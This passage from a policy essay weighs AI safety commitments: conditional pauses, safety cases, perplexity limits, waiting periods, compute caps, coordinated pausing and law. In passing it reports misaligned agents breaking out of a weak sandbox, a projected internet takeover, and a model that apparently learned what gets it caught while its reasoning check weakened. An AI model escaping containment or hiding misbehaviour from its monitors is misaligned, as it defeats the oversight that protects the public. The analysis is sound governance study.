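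One critic suggested filling the gap now with named judges instead of a test. For example, a developer could promise to go ahead only if two of three named, cautious researchers accepted its evidence. Hubinger didn't want to specify the test so early because developers could easily game a bad one. Naming judges avoids some of that problem, and a developer's refusal to name any would suggest that it didn't expect to pass. But judges can't see dangerous goals that no test reveals, so in the hard case the proposal works only if they are willing to withhold approval for years.

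By 2026, Anthropic had not filled the gap as Hubinger hoped. At its automated R&D threshold, it promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, so it can reach the gap and continue. This removes the part of Hubinger's plan meant to protect people if alignment turned out to be hard. He did say that governments would have to turn the voluntary policies into law, which matters more than the title of a voluntary policy suggests.

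### When a pause should start

In 2023, Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he usually expects worries about new technology to be overblown, but that AI was a big exception. He favoured a global pause in principle, but later thought that pausing in 2023 would have been worse than pausing at about the point where Anthropic's original policy implied a pause. Researchers would have lost the chance to study more capable models, and he could see almost no reduction in catastrophic risk to make up for it.

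Amodei agrees, writing that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He says today's models are an almost endless source of insight into how training succeeds and fails.

The case for waiting to pause is strongest when alignment is moderately hard, because experiments on capable models then shorten the work. If alignment requires a theory worked out beforehand, experiments help less, and an early pause gives theorists more time. Waiting also makes a pause harder in some ways, since companies will have more revenue to protect and there may be less warning.

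Karnofsky compared an early pause with a later one, but the later pause hasn't happened, and Anthropic has since dropped the pledge that implied it. He admits that the will to slow AI down is much weaker than he had hoped and that some of the scaling-policy project's founding hopes now look untenable, but he thinks calls for an immediate pause are even less realistic. One of his critics replied that a short early pause would have been useful mainly as practice that made a later, longer pause more likely. This critic would ideally have stopped at about the capability level expected in early 2027, but wanted to stop as soon as possible because the world was nowhere near ready to coordinate by then.

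One writer has proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments. People would ask what conditions they would have set in 2020, check whether models have met them, and act as if they had made the commitment then. The writer's conditions include AI that appears deceptive or misaligned, or that pretends to be aligned. The writer argues that models have met or nearly met all the conditions, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and companies have put them in place.

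The proposal guards against people's tendency to explain away a threshold once a model reaches it. Anthropic rewrote its automated R&D threshold twice in 2026 before declaring it met. But nobody can check what someone would have promised in 2020, and whoever chooses the conditions now already knows which ones models have met. Someone in 2020 might also have treated deception as a reason to stop only if the model could do serious harm. The promises companies published in 2023 are better evidence of a changing standard.

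The condition for ending the pause may also never be met, because if alignment is hard, researchers may never agree on which safeguards are sufficient. That would be an acceptable reason to stay stopped, but the proposal would then amount to an indefinite stop and would need the political support for one.

### Why the assumptions fail together

The chain of six assumptions looks different if one unknown affects all of them. Suppose the easy, intermediate and hard cases are equally likely, and each assumption has a 95 percent chance of holding in the easy case, 70 percent in the intermediate case and 20 percent in the hard one. Suppose also that the assumptions are independent within each case. The chance that all six hold is then

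- 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent, in the easy case
- 0.70⁶, or about 12 percent, in the intermediate case
- 0.20⁶, or less than 0.01 percent, in the hard case.

The average is about 28 percent. Multiplying the six assumptions' average chances, about 62 percent each, as if they were independent would give only 5.5 percent. So the shared cause makes the commitment more likely to work overall, but almost all of that success comes in the easy case, where people need the protection least. The numbers are invented, but the pattern will appear whenever difficulty lowers all six chances together.

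A harder alignment problem also limits what an observer can learn from a good record. If a commitment works ten times on problems with known solutions, the observer learns a lot about the company's competence and honesty but very little about what it would do if it knew of no solution.

The assumptions also affect one another. Weak evidence about a model's goals makes it harder to say what the safeguards must achieve, which lengthens the pause and gives rivals more time to overtake the developer. It also means a rival can sincerely believe that the danger is small. In the two-developer game, that rival expects little benefit from a joint pause and continues.

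A comment on StanislavKrym's post argues that the more careful company shouldn't stop alone if things go well 80 percent of the time when it moves fast, but only 60 percent when a less careful one does. This argument also depends on how hard alignment is. Both companies probably succeed in the easy case and fail in the hard case, so the 20-point gap it relies on is largest at intermediate difficulty. A careful company in the hard case therefore has little safety reason to race. But the hard case may look like an easier one, so the company may go on believing that its care makes the difference.

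### Whether visible failures would strengthen the will to stop

A more hopeful argument is that harder problems appear earlier, so if alignment is difficult, models should misbehave while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. People would then take the danger seriously, rivals would agree about it, and a long pause would become politically possible.

In a 2025 interview, Amodei said the arguments for danger were strong enough to worry him, but not to make two competing superpowers stop. He said they would need really convincing evidence of a threat to civilization.

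The Hugging Face incident was a fair test of the argument, and it changed minds inside the industry. Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down: the incident and AI's growing ability to speed up AI research. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. But *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the employees asked for the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. They wrote that the tools to do so don't yet exist.

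The two governments that matter most were much less willing. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Beijing dismissed the calls for one as "fearmongering". The White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and backed embedded evaluators in a voluntary accord with the companies. These steps could make a future agreement easier, but they don't commit either country to stop anything.

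So the failures of 2026 strengthened the will to stop, enough to produce pauses of several weeks and a delay of at least six weeks. The pauses in the table that require national or international agreement last between 5 and 37 months. A worse incident might produce a stronger reaction, but it would also leave less time. Amodei estimated in September that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. If developers had started work on the day he wrote that, they would have had to pause for up to six months if the work took 365 days, and for at least two years if it took 1,095.

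People also disagree about what the incidents mean. Alberto leaves open whether the hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence. There is some evidence for both, since OpenAI's sandbox was poorly secured and its agents behaved badly. Someone who blames the sandbox will think better security is enough, while someone who blames the agents' goals will want a much longer pause.

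The argument is weakest in the hard case. Clumsy misbehaviour shows that something is wrong, but developers then train against it. When it stops, they may be unable to tell whether the model is better aligned or has learned what gets it caught, as happened with Astra. If the problem is harder, visible failures may therefore continue for a while and then become rarer before researchers have solved it. The public would then lose its reason to support a long pause.

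## What to change in a commitment when an assumption fails

A commitment with a weak assumption may still be fixable, since people have proposed a remedy for most of the assumptions. But each remedy relies on a new assumption, which may be no safer than the one it replaces.

### If the tests can't be trusted

Under an ordinary commitment, a developer may continue until a test suggests danger. The obvious remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer must stop unless it can show that continuing is safe. Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development whenever a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests. A broader version, which Westover calls safety-case-based pacing, requires a convincing argument that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the developer halts development until it addresses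 their concerns.

A test that finds nothing is then no longer enough to show that a model is safe. But this remedy still depends on the developer stopping when the auditors say no, and on the auditors being able to tell a good argument from a bad one. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous and that a test catches 60 percent of the dangerous ones. The dangerous models that go ahead then make up 8 percent of all models. If auditors instead approve only 10 percent of the dangerous models, that share falls to 2 percent. The drawback is that they may also hold back many safe models. But if pressure from companies and politicians leads them to approve half of the dangerous models, the share rises to 10 percent, and the public is worse off than it was with the imperfect test.

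Westover expects the auditors to give in to heavy pressure to let AI progress continue. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgements, and companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Vague standards would also let regulators favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety.

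Westover's other main objection is that the plan slows development too late, which leaves time for thieves to steal a company's research and makes international agreement harder. A company that slows down now visibly gives something up, which is better evidence of its intentions than a promise to stop later. And since nobody knows when a conditional pause will begin, there may be too little time to negotiate.

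Amodei's proposal partly answers the objection about timing. In the passages that Lifland quotes, he asks for a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. An authority that can block a training run can act much earlier than one that can only block a product. Blocking a run still doesn't protect the company's algorithms from theft, so a commitment of this kind needs a separate security requirement.

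The objection that nobody can make the case is harder to answer, and Westover's colleagues at the AI Futures Project come closest to answering it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say their best guess at the ideal system is a maximum level of risk enforced by outside assessors. Such a limit would reward companies for anything that makes AI safer. For example, they might all agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because this would lower each company's assessed risk. The group also accepts that the system needs preparation and could go badly wrong under an incompetent or malicious government, so it would start with simpler rules. Its example of a limit is an existential risk of 1 percent a month, which compounds to about 11 percent over a year for a company that stays at the limit.

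Westover also lists the danger that these reviews might pause AI for too long. If nobody can make the case, an honest auditor has to reject every dangerous model, which would come close to the international ban Westover would like. The standard is therefore strict enough, but auditors might not enforce it against a large company with a finished model. Readers can look for evidence that they would, such as a case they have rejected.

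### If nobody foresaw the threat

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that isn't tied to a particular threat. He wants developers to measure how well their models predict text, on the theory that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Let p be the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The model's log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in a sample, so a lower score means better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's sample is a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training.

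The scores and abilities below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column shows each score as the geometric average probability that the model assigns to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
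| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which nobody can yet name |

Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought, a check that already became weaker with Astra. This is still an if-then commitment, but it no longer requires the developer to foresee the threat. It does require a model's ability to predict to be a good guide to how dangerous it is. The proposal also leaves a large gap because, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes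 Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki doesn't say what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses, quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Developers use different test data and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, the score will fall more slowly, but each small drop will mean a larger increase in intelligence. If the minimum is 0.60, for example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.72 to 0.68 removes a third. A limit that looks only slightly below today's scores could therefore permit a large increase in intelligence.

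Critics quickly pointed out that scores are also hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models get lower scores per token. For example, a model that scores 0.76 on a text of 1,000 tokens has a total error of 760. If another company's model predicts the same text equally well but divides it into 1,300 tokens, its score is 760 / 1,300, or about 0.58. The second model would appear far past a limit of 0.68 without being any better.

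This is fairly easy to fix. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark Tokenizer Normalized* describes a method that multiplies each score by the number of tokens to get the total error, then converts the total to a common number of tokens. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting the error per byte of text instead. Microsoft has already shown that two companies can compare scores. It tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, dividing the text in the same way, and reported 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is harder to arrange a shared set of test data that no developer has trained on, which such comparisons need. Suleyman described Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data as a special case.

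A more serious problem is that perplexity misses capabilities gained after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without improving their perplexity scores. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also shows mathematically that perplexity won't always favour the more accurate of two models.

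A developer might also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a company could easily worsen its perplexity score while barely hurting the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought perplexity was still harder to game than most alternatives.

Perplexity would be more useful as an extra warning sign than as the only limit. A company could promise that whenever a base model's perplexity is much lower than that of any earlier model, outsiders will test it for new abilities before training continues. This would catch some unexpected abilities that a list of named threats would miss. The testers still wouldn't know what to look for, since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

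### If the warning comes too late

When the warning time is too short, a developer can slow its progress continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. The most worrying cause of rapid progress is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei wants US law to impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before developers can use a much more capable model to improve later models' abilities. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

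The gain is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a new model makes research k times as fast. Work that takes W days without the model would take W / k days with it, so by waiting W days, the developer gives itself

W × (1 − 1/k) more days.

The developer with a 122-day doubling time needed 240 days but had only 183, because its models doubled the pace of research when they were halfway to the dangerous level.

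| Waiting period | Warning time | Pause still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183 days | 57 days |
| 14 days | 190 days | 50 days |
| 60 days | 213 days | 27 days |
| 90 days | 228 days | 12 days |

The wait gains more time when models speed up research more, but for each new model it never gains more than its own length.

In Lifland's much fuller simulation, fully automated AI research arrives about two months later with the longer wait and two weeks later with Anthropic's 14-day trial. The delays to automating nearly all white-collar work are larger, at 3.5 to 5 months with the longer wait and about four weeks with the trial. All these numbers are very uncertain, and the ones for the longer wait assume that the policy starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. In August, Lifland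 and colleagues suggested letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

Someone has to decide which work counts as improving a model's abilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that during the 14 days, Anthropic will still use new models for security and safety research once it has confirmed they are safe to use internally. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between exempt and forbidden work. That line is hard to draw even for an honest company because, as *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) points out, reinforcement learning from human feedback is a safety technique that also made models more capable.

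Another remedy is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies devote at least 70 percent of their computing to running models for outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't need to judge whether each project concerned safety, because a company that used this share to make its models more capable would be giving the results to its rivals. As a stopgap, Westover would accept a cap on research computing of either zero or 10 percent of companies' total computing spending at the end of 2026.

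Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power to any limit on the models themselves. If a company is barred from training a better model but can keep doing research, it accumulates better algorithms, and whoever steals them gets all that progress at once. But better algorithms also weaken a cap, because they let a company do more with the same computing power. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, speaking in a personal capacity, thinks much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

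In the normal year described earlier, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple. If a cap stopped the growth in computing power but didn't affect efficiency, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of ninefold. The sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy would then give about 595 days of warning instead of 298. The warning time could be even longer, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. But regulators would have to keep tightening the cap to stop progress altogether.

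Waiting periods and caps rely less on a well-timed warning, but they lose the appeal that if-then commitments had for people who doubted the danger. Those people would have to accept a rule that slows companies from the start, so adopting one requires much more agreement about the risk.

### If a lone pause would not hold

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. Alaga and Schuett, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already worked out how one developer's test result could stop the others.

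In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies the other developers, directly or through a third party. All of them then stop developing and releasing similar models, restrict access to similar models they have already released, and stop publishing related research. Meanwhile, the developer that found the danger contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett would set higher than the threshold for pausing.

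The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract with penalties, an auditor shared by all the developers, or law. Alaga and Schuett thought public pressure was too weak. They doubted that companies would sign a binding contract, and a company that did sign might break it and pay the fine. They thought the shared auditor was the best compromise between what would work and what was realistic, and that the law should eventually require pausing.

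When two developers test privately, their results can conflict. A shared trigger removes that risk by binding both developers to one auditor's result. In the earlier example, a developer needed to be 59 percent sure that its rival would pause, but the risk of conflicting tests left it only 54 percent sure. With a shared trigger, its confidence rises to 90 percent, the chance that the rival honours a positive result, so both pause.

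The scheme still depends on the tests, and it creates new ways to cheat. A leading company might report a false alarm to hold back its rivals, and a lagging one might want a pause to catch up. The scheme also needs a definition of "similar" models, which Alaga and Schuett leave to later research. They expected US pauses to be too short for China to catch up meaningfully. That may be true of a pause of several weeks, but not of the much longer pauses that a hard alignment problem would require.

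Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warned in 2026 that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If restricting output is the agreement's only purpose, the agreement is illegal whatever its safety benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court weighs its benefits against its harms. Companies that invest together in safety research but set their own timetables are therefore in a much better legal position than companies that agree to slow down, although a law on cooperative research gives those joint investors only partial protection.

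Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make separate promises without discussing them, or let an auditor pass on news of a failed test. They imagine that separate contracts with a third party would avoid antitrust problems, but say they are not antitrust experts. Making promises without discussion is the most cautious option but the least useful for coordination, because companies that can't discuss their plans get less assurance that the others will pause. Amodei has asked for government mediation or waivers from competition law. A law requiring every company to pause would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

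### What evaluators and governments could add

Even a company that wants to pause with its rivals has to know whether they have stopped, and embedded evaluators could help it find out. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without approval, although Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models work.

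UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may publicly describe and dispute the removals. METR was the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. So a claim that outsiders have checked a model means little unless the reader knows which level of access they had.

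The six researchers have real access, though less than employees have, but they are too few to read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and predicts that they will spend most of their time just keeping up. METR's November finding about Anthropic's doubled pace shows that outside evaluators can report uncomfortable results, but they can't order the company to stop.

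Amodei would give that power to the government. His essay proposes five principles for US law:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before release and when they begin training it or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or testers that it licenses, examine the models, and the government can block release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
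3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies observe a waiting period before using a new model to improve later ones.
5. The government can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

The last principle is the original if-then formula, except that the government, rather than the developer, decides whether to stop. As Amodei describes it, the block doesn't depend on how far ahead a company is or how careful its rivals are. He is therefore asking for a law stricter than what Anthropic now promises on its own. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument about collective action, because a US law would bind its American rivals too.

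Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. A company that obeyed the rules could still be liable if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care.

Mowshowitz supports risk reports but can't see how to specify one that a company such as xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He also wants Amodei to explain how the tests and audits would be enforced. Lifland thinks that disputes over what to block are unavoidable with today's methods of assessing risk, but that giving a government the power to block is better than trusting companies to weigh the public interest. That comparison seems right, but a government might not use the power. Alaga and Schuett warn that companies might lobby for weak rules and that a government might expect its regulators to go easy on the industry. A law would be more dependable if it required a halt when a company missed a deadline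 or failed a stated test, and left the regulator to decide only when to lift the halt.

### If the safeguards may be impossible to build

All these remedies work best if developers can eventually make a dangerous model safe. A ban is the consistent remedy for anyone who doubts this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Westover would seek an international ban that lasts until there is a science of building powerful AI safely.

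A ban needs no warning time and no estimate of how long the safeguards will take. But somebody has to define the forbidden systems and recognize one before a company builds it, which raises the testing problem again. A national ban also leaves other countries free to continue, which is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt.

### What the law requires now

No law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires an automatic pause when a model reaches a capability threshold. Amodei describes the three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) as transparency legislation and argues that it is time for more binding rules.

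California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It could penalize a developer for ignoring a pause that the developer promised in its framework, but the law doesn't require developers to promise one. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. New York's law imposes similar duties and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

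The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine one that refuses. The Act does not explicitly give the Commission power to halt training in the United States.

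Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This comes closer to requiring a pause than any of the other rules, but the developer sets the criteria and makes the first judgement.

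### The remedies compared

| Assumption that the remedy drops | Remedy | What it keeps or adds | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test can find the capability | Halt unless a safety case convinces outside auditors | Keeps: the developer stops. Adds: auditors can judge the case and will reject a bad one | Nobody knows how to make such a case for a dangerous model |
| The developer foresaw the threat | Common limits based partly on perplexity | Keeps: the developer stops and rivals join in. Adds: prediction is a good guide to danger | Models can become far more capable without a better score |
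| The warning comes early enough | A waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Keeps: rivals don't cancel the benefit. Adds: someone can separate safety work from other research | For each model, it gains no more time than its own length |
| The warning comes early enough | Caps on computing for AI research | Keeps: rivals don't cancel the benefit. Adds: auditors can trace how companies use their computing | More efficient algorithms weaken the cap |
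| Rivals stop without being asked | Coordinated pausing | Keeps: the test can find the capability. Adds: a shared trigger that competition law allows | Companies may be unable to agree on it legally |
| The developer stops voluntarily | Embedded evaluators and a legal power to block models | Keeps: the test can find the capability. Adds: a competent government that is willing to act | Evaluators can't stop a company, and a government may choose not to |
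| The safeguards can be built | A ban on superintelligent AI | Keeps: someone can recognize the forbidden system. Adds: other countries accept the ban | Countries that don't accept it can continue |
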